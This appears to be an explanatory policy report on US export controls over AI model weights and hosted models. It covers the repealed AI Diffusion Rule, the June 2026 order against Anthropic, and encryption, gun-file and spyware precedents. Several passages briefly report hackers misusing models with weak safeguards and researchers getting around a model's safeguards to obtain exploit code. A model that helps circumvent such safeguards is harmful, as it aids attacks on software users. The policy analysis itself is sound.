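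The hackers still seem to prefer DeepSeek, and evidently not only because its models are open. Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, told NDTV that Western models were "highly sought-after" but that their stricter safeguards meant they took much more effort to misuse. DeepSeek's models were also cheap to run. TeamT5 had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that is also open, and thought the model was too expensive for hackers.

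If Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights itself, openness probably made the campaign cheaper, harder to interrupt and perhaps larger, but the campaign would probably have been possible without it. If it used DeepSeek's servers, the company's lax safeguards are to blame, and keeping the weights closed would have made no difference. In both cases the model came from China, so it would still have been available under a US ban on publishing weights.

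Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Business Standard in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before release, and that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship. But hackers can keep using the DeepSeek weights they have already downloaded.

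## What have US export controls done about model weights?

US export controls have so far not restricted published weights. The government created a control on closed weights in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the control, and removed it from the regulations in November 2026. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to two hosted models, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone.

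### What counts as published

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technology as well as goods, but they don't cover published material, which anyone can send to any country without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" when it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination" (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

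The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* then lists ways of making something public, beginning with subscriptions open to anyone who wants one, public libraries and conferences. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guide from a US national laboratory, includes the item that fits open weights best, "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". There are exceptions for certain encryption software and certain files for making firearms, but none for model weights.

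A developer that uploads its weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download seems to fit this description easily. The phrase "without restrictions" raises a small doubt, because many open models, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, come with a licence. BIS doesn't seem to have regarded such licences as an obstacle, since its 2025 rule on weights used "open-weight" and "published" more or less interchangeably.

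### Does a leaked file become published?

It is harder to say whether leaked weights count as "published". On 3 March 2023 anyone could download LLaMA through a public link, but Meta had not agreed to that. The definition in section 734.7 doesn't cover who has to make the file available or whether that person needs the owner's permission.

Arguably, a leaked file is published as soon as it is on a public site. The list of examples covers postings on the internet and doesn't distinguish authorised postings from others. This reading also fits the purpose of the exclusion, since a licence requirement achieves little once everyone already has the item. It would also keep ordinary users from breaking the rules unknowingly. The leaked LLaMA files were identical to the official ones, so a person who received a copy from a friend could not have told from the file whether it was controlled.

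The opposite reading relies on the words about restrictions. Meta's licence still barred people from passing LLaMA on, and the company sent takedown notices to enforce its rights, so the file was still under restrictions on "further dissemination". A note to the neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), on fundamental research, also supports this reading. Research results intended for publication are outside the regulations, but the regulations apply once a company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary. The note concerns a company's decision about its own research and doesn't mention leaks, but it does make the holder's choice decisive. A practical objection to the first reading is that a thief could end the controls on a file simply by posting it.

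In 2025, BIS included "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" in its list of people who can use closed weights, so theft alone does not turn closed weights into published ones. That covers a thief who keeps the file private, but BIS did not say whether the weights become published if the thief puts them on BitTorrent.

The wording therefore doesn't settle the matter. It fits the restrictive reading somewhat better, though the permissive one fits its purpose. The answer matters mostly to people who want to obey the law, such as a US company that wants its Singapore office to test a leaked model it found online, and much less to anonymous users of forums such as 4chan.

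### The first control on weights

The first US export control written for model weights came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with chips, but it also added weights to the government's list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

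It covered the weights of closed models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. To count operations, the rule gives the example of a simple network, in which each training example takes two operations per weight to process and another four to work out the adjustments. For $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of text, the total is

$$C = 6ND.$$

By this count, training the largest LLaMA model of 2023 took $6 \times 65.2 \times 10^{9} \times 1.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about 1/180 of the threshold. A model with two trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning the data did not.

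BIS singled out weights because a model's other components are easier to get. Architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, while producing weights at this scale takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS chose the number of operations as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations because smaller models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not have worked.

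Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial of applications for all but 18 listed places, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS made the policy this strict because weights are easy to copy. It observed that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, and that stopping the file from spreading further would be hard.

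AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the rule, includes a licence exception for allies called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It let developers send controlled weights without a licence to organisations in the 18 places if their parent companies were also based there or in the United States. Developers could also send them to those organisations' facilities in most other countries if the facilities met certain security standards. The exception did not allow exports to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

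The rule did not restrict two common activities. Companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places could let their foreign employees work with controlled weights without a deemed-export licence. Customers anywhere could also keep using hosted models through an app or API, because BIS imposed "no new restrictions" on that use. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored, and it presented hosted access as the safer way to let other countries benefit.

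### Foreign models and distilled models

BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Such rules were written for factories, and this one treated a data centre as the plant and its chips and servers as major components. If those components were subject to US controls, so were the weights trained on them. According to AGORA's text, fine-tuning or quantizing the model afterwards did not remove the controls.

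A closed model that a French company trained in France on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed US permission to leave the country, unless the exception for allies applied. A closed Chinese model trained on chips made with US technology could have needed it too. But BIS could have enforced the rule only if it found out about the transfer, and a Chinese company with no business in the United States would have had little to fear from ignoring the rule. The control would no longer have applied if the company had published the weights.

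A technical note covered models trained on the outputs of other models, which bears on the distillation disputes of 2026. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations spent on training it. For example, a model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be well below the threshold on its own. If it passed the 10 percent mark using data from a closed model that took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, its total would be at least $1.3 \times 10^{26}$, above the threshold.

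The 10 percent condition would probably have exempted most distillers, because it would have applied only to companies that built a large part of their training around another model's answers. Even the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained of amount to only about 1 percent of LLaMA's training text, and current models use far more text than LLaMA did.

### How open releases moved the threshold

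ECCN 4E091 had two exclusions related to open models. The simpler one exempted published weights and most models derived from them. The other raised the threshold for closed models whenever the best published model became good enough. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

The threshold depended on how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. Call this number $M$. The effective threshold was then

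$$T = \max(10^{26}, M).$$

Suppose the most advanced published model took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, and no published method could have matched it with fewer. Then $M = 2 \times 10^{26}$, and the threshold doubles. A closed model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would no longer need a licence, but one trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ still would.

The threshold depends on how many operations it would take to match the open model using published methods, even if its developer used more or fewer. If the publisher had been wasteful, and a published method could have produced an equally good model with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the threshold would rise only to that figure. If a developer used unpublished methods to train an open model with only $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but everyone else would need $2 \times 10^{26}$ to match it by published methods, the threshold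 would still rise to $2 \times 10^{26}$.

Models derived from published weights remained outside the control unless the extra training exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or 25 percent of $M$, whichever was higher. Open releases raised this limit too. (The rule's preamble gives the fixed figure as $2 \times 10^{25}$, but the regulation itself uses $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.)

| Operations needed to match the best published model ($M$) | Threshold for closed models | Extra training allowed on published weights |
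|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| $10^{27}$ | $10^{27}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ |

As the top row shows, a modest open release changed nothing. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Above that threshold, each new open model that used more computation than any before it would have loosened the control. Nothing would have tightened it again, because the rule stated, to give exporters certainty, that the threshold should not fall when methods improved. The rule applied regardless of who published the model, so a strong open release by DeepSeek or Alibaba would have freed American companies to export closed models that had previously needed a licence.

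BIS's reasoning holds for a thief who wants a good general model, but it is less convincing for one who wants a particular skill, because the rule compared models by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model could score below the best open model on average and still be well worth stealing because it is much better at breaking into computer networks.

The threshold would also have depended on the unsettled question of whether a leaked model counts as published. If it does, one theft could have raised the threshold for the whole industry. Suppose someone had posted a stolen model that took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, and no published method could match it with fewer. The control would then no longer have covered any closed model trained with fewer operations, including those of companies that had never had a security failure.

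The exclusion for published weights meant that a developer could have posted its weights for the entire world without a licence, but would have faced a presumption of denial if it had wanted to sell the same file to one carefully vetted bank in India. BIS defended the difference by saying that open models were weaker than the best closed ones and that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It mentioned small companies that build translation software on open weights and independent researchers who study safety. The difference probably mattered little, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to give it away.

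### How the control ended

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and BIS never enforced it. On 13 May the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The announcement did not remove the text from the regulations, and ECCN 4E091 stayed there for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS had said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, and companies were unsure which parts were still valid.

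The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the replacement on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and described it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The announcement doesn't mention weights, but the rule does, because it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

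Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule deletes ECCN 4E091 and took effect on 19 November, the day BIS published it. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, gives its citation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, as 91 FR 74970. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The government abolished its only standing control on weights without ever enforcing it, so there is no record of how well it would have worked, how many licences companies would have requested, or whether a foreign developer would have obeyed. The repeal did not give closed weights the exemption that published weights have, and BIS can still use its powers over particular users and purposes. It used one of those powers when it sent a letter to Anthropic five months before the repeal.

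### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this included foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell one company confidentially, without first issuing a regulation, that a particular transaction now requires a licence.

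According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarises, another US company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could have had the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had issued an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with AI developers over the release of such models.

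Anthropic answered that it could not block only foreigners at short notice. It had no way to verify every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The company disabled both models worldwide, which also cut off American customers, whom the order did not mention.

Commerce gave two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

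Lawyers found the second ground a poor match for the order. Harvard Law Review notes that the provision concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to Canadians and Germans as well as Russians, and that the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk, but it too considers a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

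On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to strike down the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing mainly that Congress had never given Commerce this power.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter gave no exemption for Fable 5, which had been the more widely available model.

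The government withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, a blog post by Corgea, a security company that opposed the controls, reports that Fable 5 then became available to everyone again, while access to Mythos 5 remained limited. The withdrawal removed most of what Legion had asked the court to undo, so the court is less likely to rule on whether the order was lawful.

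Although both measures were export controls on AI models, the June order reached much further than ECCN 4E091 had.

| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of any closed model above the threshold | Two named models of one company |
| Foreign customers of a hosted model | No new restriction | Licence required |
| The developer's foreign employees | Exempt at companies from the US and listed places | Licence required, until 26 June for Mythos 5 |
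| Allied countries | Licence exception | No exception |
| Notice | Public rule, four months to comply | Confidential letter, immediate effect |

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Hardly anyone disputes that sending a model's weights abroad is an export, because the recipient gets the technology itself. A user of a hosted model gets only its answers, but the Commerce Department treated use by foreigners as an export too, on the theory that letting them use the model amounts to a "release" of it.

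BIS had long taken the opposite view of cloud services. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has relied on and that are still on the BIS website. Under these opinions, letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

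The regulations' treatment of release also suggests that letting someone query a model does not release its technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question does not see its weights, architecture or code.

Congress seems to have doubted the government's powers too. The Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and WilmerHale notes that BIS itself lobbied for it. That lobbying makes it harder for Commerce to claim that the existing statute was always clear, though it is not conclusive, because an agency may request a power it already has just to remove doubt.

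The government's best argument is probably distillation. If a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions, then access to the model slowly transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review expected Commerce to argue this and thought the argument could be answered from the existing regulations. Under those rules, giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat session shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

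This comparison seems sound for ordinary users but weaker for the campaigns of 2026. Reconstructing a program's source code is laborious, whereas the companies Anthropic accused were allegedly harvesting millions of answers. Even so, those answers were training data for a different model, not Claude's weights. A rule against harvesting would also be quite different from an order that stopped a Canadian lawyer from using the model at all.

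Harvard Law Review discusses another theory, suggested by law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model tells someone abroad how to build such an item, the answer could be technology, and the developer plainly releases it to the user. This avoids the question of whether the user "sees" the model. However, the order covered the models, not particular answers, and it didn't name any controlled items that the answers would help to produce. Mayer Brown also notes that the order doesn't address this, though it accepts that BIS may have been concerned only with the models' offensive output.

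Rozenshtein's theory would support a much narrower measure. Commerce could forbid a developer to supply, say, working attack code to foreigners, and leave the developer to block answers that contain it. That would restrict the dangerous use without shutting down the harmless ones. But it would depend on the developer's safeguards, and a report that people could get around them had alarmed officials in the first place.

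Harvard Law Review also raises the published exclusion as a "plausible out" for Anthropic. Nobody could download Fable 5, but if using a model counts as receiving it, then a company that sells access to anyone with a credit card has made the model available to the public. Such access is much like a subscription, which the regulation lists as a way to publish. If using a model doesn't count as receiving it, there was no export. Commerce could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers do with the answers, so Fable 5 was never available "without restrictions". The exclusion hardly helps Anthropic with Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected users.

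Other statutes don't clearly fill the gap. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but they are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects the free flow of "informational materials". Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5's answers are such materials.

Under the law as it stood in June, the case against treating access as an export looks stronger. The government's position was stronger as policy than as law. Someone looking for flaws in a foreign bank's software doesn't need the weights if a hosted model can find them, and ECCN 4E091 would not have stopped them. The chip rule of November 2026 suggests that BIS has grown more confident about regulating remote access, but the rule applies to the chips in a data centre and doesn't cover whether a model's answers are an export.

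The order had an effect only because Anthropic had kept the weights of Fable 5 closed. If Anthropic had published them a week earlier, the EAR's exclusion for published material would have covered them, and the order would have done almost nothing.

### Narrower controls, or monitoring

Khawam (September 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only "at the right chokepoints", meaning places where someone can still block the model or what it depends on.

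The two attempts so far support the idea that export controls depend on a provider who can refuse access. Controls suit transfers of closed weights because the developer holds the file, knows the recipient and can refuse. They can also work on hosted models, although the June order was so broad that it cut off the people it was supposed to protect. They work poorly on later copies of an open model, since the person providing the copy may be anonymous, abroad or unaware of the rule.

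A narrower control would also have to describe what it covers. ECCN 4E091 relied on the number of training operations, which is easy to count but only a rough measure of danger. The June order named two models and left other companies unable to tell whether theirs would be next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could work out which technical features concern it and then publish them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items without a permanent entry. Every developer could then check its models against the same description. BIS would still have to find such a description, and tests of hacking ability are harder to put into a regulation than a number of operations.

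None of this would restrict American companies that want to publish their weights. In July 2024, NTIA's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. NTIA looked at marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible, and did not find enough evidence to justify restrictions. It did not rule out future restrictions, and it advised the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act, if necessary by limiting access. BIS relied on this report when it exempted open weights six months later, and repeated that the government would keep monitoring them.

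That advice was sensible for the models of 2024. BIS followed it partly because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. That comparison now needs checking again, because Moonshot claims that its open Kimi K3 beats some closed frontier models at certain tasks. Nobody can recall published weights, so a useful warning has to come from tests of models that are still closed.

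The government would then need a legal tool, and it currently has no obvious one. Because published weights are outside the EAR, BIS would probably have to add an exception to section 734.7, as it did for encryption software and firearm files, and then defend it in court.

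## What happened when governments tried to control other files?

Controls on encryption software and on files for printing guns both led to lawsuits, and neither kept determined people from getting the files. Two other precedents are the leak of a US intelligence agency's hacking tools and a 2013 agreement to control spyware exports.

### PGP and the encryption controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before 1996 the US government listed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, and exporting them required a State Department licence. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, which was too few to be safe. In January 1997 the graduate student Ian Goldberg used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key by trial and error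 in three and a half hours.

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a strong email encryption program, in the first half of 1991. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls sending it to friends on 5 June. One posted it to a network used by political activists around the world, and another put it on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. Zimmermann had asked for a "US only" tag on the Usenet posting, not knowing that the tag was only advice to readers and had little effect on where copies went. Volunteers in several countries then adapted the program to other computers, and by September 1992 it was available in about ten languages.

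Customs agents contacted Zimmermann in February 1993, and a grand jury in San Jose investigated him for three years, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 and declined to explain why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*. By then the investigation had made PGP more popular.

The controls covered source code on a disk or a website but not in a printed book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it.

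The controls had more effect on companies, which had to obey them. Software makers sold versions of their products with weaker encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using this "export-grade" encryption. A 2024 article by Matthew Eitel for CEPA, a Washington research institute, quotes an assessment that the controls made foreign users less secure and hurt US firms, "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals".

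Meanwhile, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that encryption development abroad was spreading to more countries. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that the 1999 survey covered 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Buyers therefore had alternatives, though a count of products doesn't show how good they were or how many people used them.

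The US government loosened its encryption export rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed keys of up to 56 bits if the manufacturer planned to add a way to recover messages. On 14 January 2000 it allowed most of the remaining exports. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, describes this as the collapse of the restrictions and gives PGP much of the credit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a more modest change, in which the government still reviewed products before sale and could block strong encryption for foreign governments and armed forces. Foreign competition and the growth of online shopping probably contributed at least as much as PGP to the change.

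### What the encryption cases decided

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech.

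In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that a computer can't run source code until another program has translated it into object code. She wrote that people write source code partly for each other, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. She also rejected the idea that expression loses its protection if it has any practical function, however small.

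The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning people needed official permission to publish. US courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security or foreign policy, a standard the court considered hardly a limit. The president could also take unlimited time to decide an application, and courts could not review the final decision.

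Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that even source code was more like a tool than speech, because most people who get encryption code want to use it rather than read it.

Bernstein's victory stopped being a precedent less than five months later, when the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government then changed its rules. Bernstein reports in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) that a judge dismissed his case because government lawyers had promised to leave him alone. She never decided whether the new rules were constitutional.

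Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and law. The Commerce Department let him export the printed textbook chapter but required a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. Junger sued and won a ruling that still stands. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

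The court still allowed the government to regulate what code does, provided it shows that the harm is real and that the restriction will "in fact alleviate" it in a direct and material way. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but found too little in the record to decide whether it did here, and sent the case back to the lower court. Under this test, a restriction would be hard to defend if foreigners could easily get an equivalent program elsewhere.

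Later courts have agreed that code can be speech but have still upheld restrictions on it. In 2001 a third appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as protected but barred a website from distributing it. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ* in 2024, a court rejected a broad First Amendment challenge to the law against such tools. Courts usually decide these cases by how strong the government's reasons are. The slogan that many programmers took from the cases, "code is speech", leaves that out.

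### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, tested the same rules in May 2013 when it published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed plastic. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while officials considered whether it had needed an export licence. The group complied, but the files were already on file-sharing sites.

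Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The lower court and then an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued, mainly because lifting it might permanently harm national security even if the government later won. One of the three appeals judges dissented on free-speech grounds. The files were already circulating, so the ruling mostly affected what one identifiable American group could put on its own website.

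In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let the group publish. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before it was to take full effect. In 2020 the government moved control of most civilian firearms from the State Department to the Commerce Department and added the exception now in section 734.7. Under that exception, posting a gun file online can require a licence if a machine can use the file as is to make the weapon or its main part. The rule took effect for the files in 2021, after more litigation.

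Government controls haven't stopped people from sharing designs for 3D-printed guns, and the designs have improved. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no regulated gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar later built and used it.

The rule is still an interesting template for controlling weights because it depends on the file's format. Commerce controlled files that a machine can use without further human work, but not articles or printed drawings, and weights are in machine-usable form as soon as training ends.

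### The NSA's leaked hacking tools

The tools behind the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks were classified, so they were already under the strictest legal control available. In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). It tried to sell them without much success, and on 14 April 2017 it posted a large set of them online for free. One tool, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over other computers on a network.

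Other governments' hackers used EternalBlue within weeks of its release. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, began spreading 28 days after the release. It locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya followed on 27 June. The two governments blamed it on the Russian military, which had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used EternalBlue and other methods to spread to companies around the world, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

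Criminal enforcement had almost no effect on this. In 2019 a judge sentenced Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had hoarded classified files at home, to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never accused him of supplying the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has publicly identified the group.

Technical measures limited the damage. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month before the leak, so the tool was useless against computers that had installed the patch. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, also slowed WannaCry by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. Stolen weights would be harder to deal with, because a model that is good at finding flaws can be used to look for others after one is patched.

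### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

About 40 countries use the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate their export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Each country applies the agreed list through its own law. In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. They were worried about European companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

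The members tried to avoid banning the exchange of malicious code, which security companies have to study, so they controlled the products used to create, deliver and command intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it. When BIS proposed a US version in May 2015, security researchers objected that it would still cover much of their ordinary work. Someone who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often has to explain in detail how to exploit it, which might have required a licence under the proposal. A conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office might have required one too, because of the rule on deemed exports. That autumn, uncertainty about the controls led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that companies can fix them.

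BIS abandoned the proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. BIS issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Governments did gain something from the controls. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls.

Spyware companies have offices, customers and invoices, so a licensing authority can find them. The difficulty was writing a definition that covered them but not the people who defend computers. A control on models with strong hacking abilities would face the same problem, and the blocked requests during Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026 suggest that automated safeguards haven't solved it either.

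### Are weights speech, machinery or data?

No court appears to have ruled on whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it usually doesn't. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights mainly tell a machine what to do, and even a skilled engineer can't read them. That makes them much more like object code, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether the First Amendment protects object code.

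Snuffle filled fewer than four printed pages, while the largest LLaMA model of 2023 would fill about 65 million, at 1,000 numbers a page.

Rozenshtein also borrows an argument from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised the reasoning in Junger's case. Kerr argued that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. If that made the padlock speech, nearly every object would be speech about itself, and no distinction would remain between speech and conduct.

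Defenders of open weights could describe them as scientific data, which people also can't read without instruments. Rozenshtein concedes that weights are in some sense a compressed version of the training text, but replies that their main use is to run the model. This is probably true of most downloads, but less true of researchers who study the numbers themselves, for example by comparing models' weights to work out which descends from which. The Ninth Circuit relied on many statements from cryptographers about how they used source code, and AI researchers could try to gather similar evidence about weights.

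Others base their argument on what a language model produces. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, and that treating it as speech is better than letting the government decide what a model may answer. A Lawfare article goes further, arguing that laws aimed at large language models regulate pure speech, so courts should apply their strictest test. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, says that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the encryption controls did.

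Even if a model's outputs are protected speech, the file that generates them isn't automatically protected. A printing press produces protected speech, but the press itself is a machine. Rozenshtein accepts, however, that protection for outputs can sometimes limit regulation of the file. He says the government could not ban a video game just because it is sold as object code, and a limit on weights might be unlawful if it kept people from using a model. In 2024 he thought most users would keep their access, since they could reach models through hosted services.

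The order against Anthropic weakened that reassurance because it also cut off hosted access. Afterward, the policy analyst Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. He also said, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, that supporters had to get beyond "code is speech". That seems right. Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file, but restricting both the weights and the hosted service would restrict what people can read and write with the model, and courts would probably find that harder to accept.

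### What a licensing scheme would need

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections either way. This is a cautious position, since the scheme would not depend entirely on one disputed question. On Rozenshtein's view, the government could usually omit these protections, while under the Lawfare article's strict test, a scheme might fail even with them.

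The encryption cases indicate what these protections would involve. The Ninth Circuit took three of them from a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship:

- The government can delay publication only for a short, fixed time.
- The applicant can get a prompt decision from a court.
- The government has to go to court to stop publication, and has to prove its case there.

Judges disagree about whether the government must always be the one to sue. The Ninth Circuit objected to unlimited discretion, so a licensing scheme would also need definite criteria. For example, it could require a licence only for models that show dangerous abilities on a published test, give officials 60 days to examine each one, and let the developer publish after that unless a judge agreed to block publication.

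This would differ from the Anthropic order, which came as a confidential letter and took effect immediately. It would also be slower and more open than national security officials like. Sixty days may be too short to find out what an attacker could do with a new model, and publishing the full test could help developers train models to pass it.

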